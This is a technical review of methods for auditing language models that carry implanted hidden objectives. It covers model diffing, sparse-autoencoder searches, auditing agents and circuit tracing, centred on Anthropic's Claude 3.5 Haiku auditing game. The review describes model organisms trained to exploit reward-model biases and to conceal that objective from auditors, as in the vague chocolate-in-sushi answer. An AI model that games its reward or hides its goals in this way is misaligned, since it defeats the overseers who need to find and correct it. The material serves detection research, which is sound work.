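Implanted objectives may also be unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from, without using a dictionary. They ran each pair on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The averages revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

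They interpreted an average difference by inserting it into the model at the end of a prompt made of repeated tokens and recording which tokens the model predicted next. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the difference to the activations while the model answered unrelated questions, which produced text resembling the fine-tuning data.

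They then gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5. With five chances to send a prompt to both models, it identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 chances. The agent with the results also scored at least 4 out of 5 on the details for 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the agent without them. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the agent's performance mostly did not differ clearly from one model to another.

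The likely cause is overfitting. If every fine-tuning example is about cake baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing cake baking all the time. When Minder's team restored the base model's values along the difference direction, all three models tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing other text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the trace. When the mix contained as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, no agent reliably identified even the general subject. However, mixing also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the implanted facts less well.

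An objective that arises by accident during a developer's main training would probably be more like the chat-training case, because the data are so varied. The Llama replication instead used documents that were all about the biases of reward models. A dictionary that finds the objective in a model like that may succeed partly because of a signal that much simpler methods can also detect. The same signal could be one reason AuditBench's document-trained models were easier to audit than its transcript-trained ones.

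### Comparisons without the model's own dictionary

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for finding differences between models using only their answers to 1,000 user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between pairs of answers, groups them and summarises each group. In the other, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the answers, and the features whose frequency differs most between the models' answers become hypotheses. This dictionary describes the text of the answers, so the comparison doesn't test what a dictionary could find inside the audited model.

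The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 on average. The sparse-autoencoder method tended to describe details. For example, when comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported more pipe and hyphen characters where the language-model method reported more tables.

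Neither method discovered that a Gemma 2 9B model had been trained to assume its user was a woman, because the model never stated this assumption in its answers to the test prompts. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

A stronger challenge to dictionaries comes from a 2026 conference paper, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tests two other methods on AuditBench's 56 models. The first subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits each matrix of differences into components,

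$$W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i w_i^\top,$$

ordered by size, with $\sigma_1$ the largest. It then keeps only the first component. This isolated the implanted behaviour well in the document-trained models, where it substantially beat earlier methods, but it barely helped with the transcript-trained ones. Like the activation differences, it seems to depend on the fine-tuning having left one dominant change.

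The paper's second method needs only the models' output probabilities. It amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's probabilities and a reference model's, which can expose words that fine-tuning has made more likely but still rare. It performed about as well as the weight method, and it also worked when a safety-prompted model replaced the original model as the reference. That matters for outside auditors, who may never get the version from before the objective appeared.

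## Searching a million features: the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The auditors of Claude 3.5 Haiku did not know what objective they were looking for. Marks and colleagues gave some of them a dictionary of about a million features from the model's middle layer, and one researcher used it to find the objective in 90 minutes. This result looks like weaker evidence for using sparse autoencoders in audits than it did in March 2025, mainly because later work on the same model has shown how much the dictionary's success depended on the text behind it.

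Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so the audit didn't involve the strongest model of its day. Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameter count isn't public.

### How the model got its objective

Anthropic's researchers first invented 52 biases that reward models might have. One was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when the dish is an omelette. A more harmful one was that answers score lower if they advise the user to see a doctor. The researchers then generated many blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts that treated these biases as fact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that these documents center on a made-up study by a research group at the University of Oxford.

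Training on the documents taught the model about the biases but did not make it exploit them. It learned to do that in a second phase, when the researchers reinforced 47 of the 52 behaviours and held back the other five. The finished model showed the held-back behaviours too, as in the Llama replication. In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the researchers are confident that the model does all this to get a high score, because behaviours such as adding chocolate to omelettes and not mentioning doctors have nothing else in common.

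This model also readily admitted its objective until the researchers trained it not to. Part of that training taught it that reward models penalise such admissions, which made concealment another way to get a high score from a reward model. When an auditor asked why a sushi recipe included chocolate, the model answered vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavour.

### Four teams, one small set of documents

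The researchers who trained the model kept its objective secret from the four teams that audited it. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours. The team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models and list all the biases.

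| Team | Sparse autoencoders | Training data | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | Won |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 31 | Won |
| 3 | No | Yes | 10 | Won |
| 4 | No | No | More than 70 | Lost |

The time each team took is a poor guide to which tools worked. Team 3 had no sparse autoencoders and took a third as long as Team 2, which had them. With only four teams, readers can't separate the value of a tool from the skill and luck of the people using it, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

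The clearest pattern in the table is that all three winning teams found the small subset of training documents about reward-model biases. This discovery decided the outcome. The teams could then get the whole list by reading the documents. They could also ask the model what it knew about biases in reward models, because it would discuss the topic even though it wouldn't admit to acting on it.

Team 4 could only send the model messages through an API, the interface outside software uses to query it. It had neither the documents nor access to the model's internals, so we can't tell from its failure which it needed more. The scoring rule also made its task harder, because a team that worked out the objective from conversations alone would still have had to find all 52 behaviours one by one, and some appear only in particular programming languages or in recipes.

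Auditors did get clues from talking to the model. Asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued with a reminder to avoid the subject of reward models. A sufficiently suspicious auditor could have worked out a lot from these clues, but not the list of 52.

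### Three ways to shorten the list

Each feature in this dictionary came with the training passages that activated it most, so an auditor who opened a feature also saw text from a handful of training documents. The difficulty was choosing which of the million features to open.

Team 1 chose by activity on a prompt. Its researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", looked up which features were active, and went through them. One simple score for this purpose is the highest activity that feature $i$ reaches on any token $t$ of the prompt,

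$$s_i = \max_t f_i(x_t).$$

The researcher inspected almost 200 features before reaching one whose passages discussed biases in reward models. The audit took 90 minutes, so the researcher spent at most about 27 seconds on each feature. At that pace, reading all million features in the dictionary would take 7,500 hours. Ranking the features by activity cut the work by a factor of about 5,000, but an auditor who stopped earlier in the list would have missed the right one.

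The prompt in that search describes a kind of misbehaviour in general terms. An auditor who has already seen something odd can start from the odd output instead, and look for the features that cause it. Let $p$ be a request for an omelette recipe together with the recipe so far, and let $y$ be the next word, "chocolate". The auditor changes the activity of feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, for instance to zero, and measures how the probability of that word changes. This steering effect can be written as

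$$E_i = \log P(y \mid p,\ f_i \to f_i') - \log P(y \mid p).$$

Suppose the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 60%, and switching off a feature for reward-model biases lowers it to 20%. The steering effect is then $\log(0.2/0.6) \approx -1.1$. A feature for eggs might be much more active on the same text, but if switching it off only lowers the probability to 57%, its effect is about $-0.05$. Ranking the features by effect instead of activity therefore puts the bias feature first.

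Measuring $E_i$ exactly takes a separate run of the model for every feature, which adds up when thousands of them are active on a prompt. For small changes at one token, the effect is approximately

$$E_i \approx (f_i' - f_i)\, v_i^\top \nabla_x \log P(y \mid p),$$

where the gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the log-probability responds to small changes in the activation $x$. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient, and each feature then needs only a dot product. An auditor can use this estimate to pick a few dozen candidates and steer those properly. The approximation gets worse as the change gets larger, so it is better for choosing candidates than for confirming them.

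This kind of test worked on the omelette recipe. Anthropic's researchers looked at the features that were active while the model wrote it and found some for reward-model biases among the cooking features. Turning the bias features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate. A feature for chocolate itself would presumably have a large steering effect too, so an auditor who ranks features by effect still has to read their labels. But a feature about reward models has no obvious connection with cooking, so it is hard to overlook near the top of the ranking.

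The third search uses the short marker that opens each of the assistant's turns in a chat, and needs neither a suspicious prompt nor an odd output. The model's activation at this marker seems to carry a good deal of information about the assistant in general. Marks and colleagues listed the features active on more than 90% of these markers. Of the 83 they found, two were about reward-model biases.

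With only 83 features on the list, an auditor who read them in random order would reach the first of the two after 28 on average, or about 13 minutes at Team 1's pace. The search also fits the definition of an objective well, since a goal that the model pursues in every conversation should be represented in nearly all of them. But it would miss a goal that the model pursued only when a conversation turned to, say, medical advice, because the relevant feature would be inactive on most markers. It also wouldn't help much if the dictionary had split the objective into 52 narrow features, because a chocolate feature is unlikely to be active before anyone has mentioned food.

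### A search engine finds the same documents

Team 1 may have succeeded simply because the prompt and the documents were about similar things. The prompt was about an AI with concerning behaviours and the documents were about AIs with unintended behaviours, so a feature might be active on both whatever this particular model's objective was. Anthropic's researchers noticed this explanation only later. At first the success astonished them, because the dictionary seemed to have extracted information that the model contained but would not reveal.

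To test this, they tried semantic search, which doesn't use the audited model. A separate, small embedding model turns the query and every training document into vectors, and the search ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query. With Team 1's prompt as the query, a document about reward-model biases ranked 20th. The researcher could have read 20 documents instead of 200 features, without using the dictionary.

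So the fastest win in the game is weak evidence that the dictionary found anything hidden. The omelette example is better evidence because the two methods give different results there.

| Starting text | Semantic search | Search by active features |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours | Document on reward-model biases at rank 20 | Feature for reward-model biases after almost 200 others |
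| An omelette recipe that includes chocolate | Other recipes | Features for reward-model biases, among ones for cooking |

An ordinary embedding model wasn't trained on the invented biases, so it doesn't link chocolate in a recipe to reward models. The audited model learned that link from the documents, so a method can pick it up by reading that model's activations but not by comparing texts. Anthropic concludes that sparse autoencoders do more than semantic search, which seems right on this comparison.

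This advantage is narrower than it sounds, though. The researchers made the comparison after the game, when they already knew what they were looking for, which makes it easier to spot a feature that reveals the bias among the cooking features. The comparison also limits semantic search to a rather unhelpful query, the recipe itself. An auditor who had noticed the chocolate would probably search for a description of the behaviour, such as an AI adding chocolate where it doesn't belong. The documents describe that bias explicitly, so semantic search might well find them.

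The dictionary should help most when the auditor can see odd behaviour but can't guess what kind of explanation to search for. Anthropic's researchers say their work doesn't settle whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice.

### An objective written down in the training data

Both searches had something to find because the model's creators had written its objective into training documents, which discussed language models that exploit these biases. A real developer's training data may contain no such text. If a model came to prefer high scores because reinforcement learning happened to reward it for gaming a flawed reward model, the training record would consist of thousands of answers and scores, with no text explaining the reason. An auditor reading the data would find little beyond examples of the behavior, such as recipes with chocolate in them.

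The documents probably also helped the dictionary learn features for the biases of reward models. These biases are surely too rare in ordinary text to get a feature in a dictionary of this size under the frequency rule. A large batch of documents about them can make them frequent enough, if the dictionary's training text includes those documents. A goal that nobody had written about would not become more frequent in this way.

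They also affected what the model could put into words. In a reply to comments on Anthropic's post, one of the researchers pointed out that training on explicit documents may have given the model a ready answer to why it put chocolate in sushi, even though it withheld that answer. A model that had acquired the same habits by reinforcement alone might have no such answer at all, and an auditor would then have to infer the goal from its parts.

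The model also revealed information about the biases in 2.4% of the texts it wrote from an empty prompt. At that rate, 100 samples have about a 91% chance of containing at least one such text. An auditor who could run the model without the chat format could have learned about the biases in an afternoon, with no dictionary and no training data. The researchers call this an artefact of how they trained the model, and would expect a rate of about zero if they had mixed the documents into its original pretraining.

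The same artefact may have helped a technique that has the model speak as someone other than the assistant. The researchers had trained the assistant to keep quiet, but not the other characters that a language model can imitate. When they let the model write both sides of a conversation, its simulated user sometimes asked the assistant about what it had been trained not to reveal. Having the model narrate about the assistant worked much better. Neither method requires looking inside the model, so sparse autoencoders weren't the only way to extract what the assistant wouldn't admit.

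### Agents play the same game

In July 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game many times. The investigator agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with Claude 3.5 Haiku, search the model's training data and look up active features. In one run, the agent suspected from the features that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it a few questions.

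Finding one such habit is much easier than finding what causes all of them. Under realistic conditions, a single agent solved the game 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick with an early hypothesis. To counter this, the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a version in which the combining agent starts from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 75% of the time ($1 - 0.87^{10}$). A success rate of 42% would then mean that the combining agent often had a correct report but chose a different answer. The assumption of independence is crude, since the agents tend to reason in the same ways, but AuditBench later found the same weakness in its own agents.

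The agents' results also give a rough idea of what sparse autoencoders added. An agent seems to have needed either semantic search or the interpretability tools to find the root cause. Conversation alone was not enough, which is consistent with Team 4's failure. Sparse autoencoders and semantic search could therefore substitute for each other in this game, though search is far easier for an auditor who has both the weights and the training data. Even with good tools, a single run took three to eight hours, so ten runs would take 30 to 80 hours of agent time, though the auditor can run them in parallel.

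The dictionary's training text mattered a great deal here too. The agents did far worse when the interpretability tools covered the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data as well as the pretraining text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study.

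A run that Anthropic published in full shows how an agent without feature tools conducted the audit and how it went wrong. The agent had semantic search, plain text search and several ways of prompting the model. At turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias from reward-model training. At turn 126 it searched the training data, got more than 175 matches and found the fictional Oxford study. By turn 132 it had concluded that training on made-up research was the cause.

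The agent then continued for another 650 turns. It noticed the same habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and reasoned that studies of reward models would never have covered such subjects. It took this as evidence against the explanation it already had, and concluded in its final report, with 95% confidence, that the cause was a much larger body of fabricated material across many fields. The report listed 139 behaviours. A simpler reading is that the model had generalised, and that finding the habits in unrelated subjects was the best evidence for a general objective. If a model has learned that adding atomic numbers in brackets raises its score whenever it mentions an element, it will add them in an answer about beekeeping too.

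Anthropic built two other agents at the same time. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations to look for anything concerning, and it found seven of ten implanted behaviours. Both numbers are well above 42%, but neither agent had to explain a behaviour's cause, which is much harder than detecting the behaviour. The investigator's own figures may overstate how well it audits in general, because the researchers used this game both to develop the agent and to test it.

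### The same audit with a dictionary trained on ordinary text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the same model and made the test harder by training the dictionary only on generic text, with none of the documents about reward-model biases. This is closer to what an auditor would face if nobody had written down the objective. They placed the dictionary just before the model's midpoint, where an earlier circuit study had located a feature for reward-model biases.

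The new dictionary did not reliably help. Agents with it won no more often than agents without it, whether or not they could also search the training data. In their reports, the agents cited relevant features, such as one for chocolate in recipes. These features represented individual biases, and none represented the idea that reward models have biases, so the agents could see many of the biases but had no feature that connected them. The auditor with 52 narrow features had much the same problem, but this time the model was a real one.

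The information was probably there in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a different tool, which they call a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation $h$ into a short written description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for keeping the error

$$\|h - \hat{h}(z)\|^2$$

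small, where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. A sparse autoencoder has to express every activation with a fixed list of features, whereas this tool can use any words it likes. They trained it on generic text as well and applied it at the same layer.

Agents with this tool identified the root cause even without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations, and found some that called the behaviour an instance of known reward-model biases. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. The mentions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where Marks and colleagues had also found their two features among 83.

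The sparse autoencoder probably missed something that the activations contained, but the new tool had an advantage. Both of its language models started as copies of the audited model, so they had learned about the Oxford study from the same documents, and the tool's descriptions might come partly from that training rather than from the activations. The descriptions also sometimes contain false details about the text, though usually on the right theme. A sparse autoencoder has far less room for such errors because its list of directions is fixed.

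The natural language autoencoder also requires a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A sparse autoencoder can process all of them with little compute. The choice of layer mattered for the new tool too. Descriptions from versions trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have found the same disconnected symptoms.

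Searching the training data was still hard to improve on when the data included the documents. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained them, often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. The new tool didn't help these agents. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data did worse, because they assumed the problem had started there and mostly searched those data instead.

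The rates from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a different agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it was unaware of the original study. They also changed the grading to give credit for evidence from inside the model as well as from the training data. That change should have favoured sparse autoencoders, so the grading is less likely to explain their poor results.

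Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat any of this on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights aren't public. They can work with the Llama replication, whose weights and training data are public. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* uses this replication.

A further test suggests that success in auditing games may not carry over to behaviour that nobody implanted. In August 2026, Anthropic gave agents a transcript in which a model had behaved in a notable way and asked whether a specific change to the situation would have altered the behaviour. Some agents could also examine the model's activations up to five times with one of three interpretability tools. Each tool had helped in earlier games on fine-tuned models, but none improved the agents' predictions over reading the transcript alone.

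## Tracing circuits to an implanted goal

Steering a feature shows whether it affects a model's answer, but not how. Suppose an auditor switches off a feature for reward-model biases and the model stops recommending chocolate for soup. She still doesn't know what turned the feature on, or which other features carried its effect to the answer. Circuit tracing is a way to find out. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), and the same team at Anthropic applied it in a companion paper to the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the implanted objective.

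### Replacing the MLP blocks

After attention brings in information from earlier tokens, each layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately, using thousands of neurons. A sparse autoencoder can identify features that are active before and after an MLP block, but the block's nonlinear neurons make it hard to trace how one feature led to another.

A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP block. It reads the vector that enters the block and predicts the vector that comes out, using a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features each read from one layer but can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities of the features in that layer are

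$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\big),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest alone. The prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k.$$

Training reduces the squared error of these predictions, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity.

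A simpler alternative to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is to train a separate transcoder for each layer. But models often strengthen the same concept over many consecutive layers, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature for it in each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1.

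A trained CLT can replace all of a model's MLP blocks at once. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a small 18-layer research model. With a CLT of 10 million features, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens didn't inflate the figure.

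The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features as the one for the 18-layer model but was less accurate. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5%, even though it used 235 features on an average token instead of 88. This fits the finding from GPT-4 that larger models need more features to reach the same error. However, the two CLTs also differed in their training text and in how Ameisen and colleagues set the sparsity penalty.

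### A graph for one prompt

A stand-in that disagrees with the original on half of these tokens is a poor guide to how the original works, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record the CLT's error at every layer and token. They also record the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, and the factors by which the model rescales its vectors. In the corrected version, they add the errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and scaling factors at their recorded values. On that one prompt, the corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original.

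Freezing also makes every direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ is the source's activity times a fixed weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(d_s^{\,\ell}\big)^\top J^\ell\, e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector that $s$ writes to the output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J^\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry a vector from the output of layer $\ell$ to the point where $t$ reads.

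An attribution graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each likely next token and each of the CLT's errors. Its edges are weighted by $A_{s\to t}$. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its activity, but some of those edges may come from error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

An example with invented numbers shows how to read such a graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this answer through features for Texas, for saying a capital and for saying Austin. Suppose the last steps of the graph look like this:

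| Source | Activity | Weight | Target | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | "say Austin" feature | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | "say Austin" feature | 1.2 |
| Error node | | | "say Austin" feature | 0.8 |
| "say Austin" feature | 4 | 1.0 | "Austin" output | 4.0 |
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.25 | "Austin" output | 1.0 |

The edges into "say Austin" add up to 4, which is its activity, and the edges into the output add up to 5. "Texas" supplies 20% of the output directly. It also supplies half of "say Austin", which supplies the other 80% of the output, so the total influence of "Texas" is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. The same calculation gives 0.24 for "say a capital" and 0.16 for the error node.

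Real graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so researchers prune them. The default setting ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, up to about 80% of total influence. In the example, "say Austin" and "Texas" account for 1.4 out of 1.8, or 78%, so pruning keeps these two and drops "say a capital". Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning removed about nine nodes in ten and cut the explained share of behaviour by only 20%, though the small contributions it removes can still matter.

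Researchers can also test the graph's predictions on the original model. Switching off "Texas" should reduce "say Austin" from 4 to 2 and the output from 5 to 2. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They often had to push features well below zero to get a clear effect.

Some of these tests almost always pass because, with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next comes from the same weights that researchers used to draw the edge. Researchers learn more from effects further along the chain, especially the change in the model's answer.

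### From the chat format to the odd behaviour

For the hidden-goal study, Lindsey and colleagues trained a separate CLT with 10 million features on the model with the implanted objective. They used only pretraining text, which included the invented documents about reward-model biases but no conversations. They already knew the objective and chose prompts they expected to bring out particular biases. The study therefore tests whether tracing can explain a known objective, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

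One feature was active almost only on passages of pretraining text that mentioned the fictional study or its biases. Lindsey and colleagues presented 100 short questions and statements both as user messages to the assistant and as plain text. The feature was active on all 100 messages but on only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases is about poems.

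Five other features seemed related to the biases, although the passages that activated them most were harder to interpret. Each was active on 19% to 100% of the messages and at most 3% of the plain texts. The CLT's training data contained no conversations, so the link between the biases and the chat format presumably comes from the model itself.

Lindsey and colleagues then traced three odd answers to their causes. In the first, a user asked for a one-line poem, and the model wrote one and then added a rhyme about having written it. The graph starts from "And", the first word of the addition. Features for the chat format and for AI activated the bias features. The bias features and features for poetry together activated features for adding something to a text that seems finished, and some of those promoted "And now".

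A question about the best law schools produced a similar graph. After listing five schools, the model usually told the user either to vote or to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. The bias features combined with features for law to activate features for phrases such as "by the way", for reporting emergencies, and for civic duty.

These two graphs help explain how one goal can produce so many unrelated habits. The bias features are active in every conversation, and the subject determines which habit appears. Suppressing the bias features made all the traced habits weaker or removed them:

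| Behaviour | Rewarded in training | Normally | With bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

The graph for the soup question was rather different, with most of the push towards "chocolate" coming from features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, and bypassing the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues think that rewarding this behaviour directly had built a fixed habit alongside the general goal. Although the path through the bias features was weak, suppressing them still changed the answer. This can happen when two answers are almost equally likely, so that a small push decides between them.

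An auditor who started with the soup recipe might therefore have followed the strongest paths, found a habit of adding chocolate to recipes, and stopped. Tracing behaviours the developers had never rewarded revealed the goal more clearly. But an outside auditor wouldn't know which behaviours those were, and the heavily rewarded ones may well be the easiest to notice.

The graphs were also readable because the CLT had a feature for the general idea that reward models have biases, and its training text included documents about that idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained a sparse autoencoder without those documents, and it had no such feature. A CLT trained the same way might also have lacked it, and the graph would then probably have shown error nodes or a few narrow features in place of the bias features.

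Lindsey and colleagues suggest inspecting the features that the chat format activates whatever the subject, so that the search doesn't have to start from a suspicious answer. Marks and colleagues had found 83 such features at the markers that open the assistant's turn. Tracing can then show what each feature leads to. A feature that merely detects a conversation should have different effects from one that makes the model add advice about voting.

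### What grows with the number of layers

A CLT feature in the first of $L$ layers writes to $L$ MLP outputs, and one in the last layer writes to a single output. If the features are spread evenly over the layers, the average is $(L+1)/2$. Each feature also needs one vector to read with. A CLT with $F$ features, for a model whose activations have $D$ numbers, therefore has about

$$P = F \times D \times \Big(\frac{L+1}{2} + 1\Big)$$

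parameters. Claude 3.5 Haiku's CLT had 30 million features. For a model with the shape of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, that many features would need about 10 trillion parameters for writing and another 0.25 trillion for reading. Per-layer transcoders need only one vector of each kind per feature.

The table compares the two for 30 million features and 16 billion training tokens, which is roughly what Ameisen and colleagues used for Haiku. The percentages are shares of Llama's training compute.

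| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.49 trillion | 10.2 trillion |
| Storage at 16 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 20 terabytes |
| Operations for dense training | $4.7 \times 10^{22}$ (0.7%) | $9.8 \times 10^{23}$ (16%) |
| Hours on a GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second | 33,000 | 680,000 |

Thirty million features over 80 layers comes to only 375,000 per layer, so this would not be an especially fine-grained dictionary.

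Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two smaller models, and the formula comes within about 5% of both. A CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or about 210 GPU-hours. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or about 3,844 GPU-hours. That is 18 times the compute for a model four or five times larger, because the number of features, the training tokens, the length of the vectors and the number of layers all increase, and their effects multiply.

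The comparison in the table is a little unfair to CLTs, because they need fewer features to do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, compared the two on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally did better there too, though not dramatically.

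Sparse kernels, which skip inactive features, also help CLTs more, because most of a CLT's parameters are for writing and only active features write. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the saving could in principle reach a factor of $L/2$. For the 80-layer model, this would cut the 16% to about 0.4%, but the parameters would still take up 20 terabytes of storage.

The public collections may lack CLTs for larger models because they would take too much memory. McDougall and colleagues released per-layer transcoders for all five Gemma 3 models, but CLTs only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, compared with 26 in the 1-billion-parameter model, and its activation vectors are almost five times as long. With the same number of features per layer, its CLT would have about 26 times as many parameters as the smaller model's.

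Outside the large companies, CLTs are still typically trained on models of about 1 billion parameters. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight GPUs. The CLT had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and about 20 billion parameters, more than 16 times as many as the model. The training text was only 300 million tokens, but the activations took up about 20 terabytes before compression and 4 afterwards. An auditor of a large open-weight model will probably have to use per-layer transcoders and accept longer graphs.

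### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and an auditor can't tell in advance which prompts those will be. The published cases are successes, and even they explain only a small part of what the model was doing. When the method works, a practised researcher can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours.

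A common reason for failure is that the graph takes attention as given. It records what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which the model looked back for a name that had followed "Aunt". Similarly, a graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows the model copying the letter B from the right option, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

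Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak in which the model began a harmful answer and then refused at the start of the next sentence. When they switched off the features that detect the start of a sentence, the model refused more directly if attention was frozen, but carried on with the harmful answer if attention could respond to the change. A hidden objective could depend on attention in a similar way, for instance if the model attends to earlier parts of the conversation that suggest someone is testing it.

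The graphs also show only active features, although a model's answer can depend on suppressed ones. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and switch off when the model recognises a name. Training against confession might conceal an objective in a similar way, by suppressing a feature that would otherwise lead the model to explain itself. That feature wouldn't appear in the graph unless the auditor thought to add it. Ameisen and colleagues look for such features by comparing pairs of prompts, but this also requires some idea of what to compare.

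Sometimes error nodes block the trace completely. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They could see that features related to refusing were active, but not what had activated them. A CLT is likely to do worst on unusual text, and an auditor who tries strange prompts to provoke strange behaviour will produce a lot of it.

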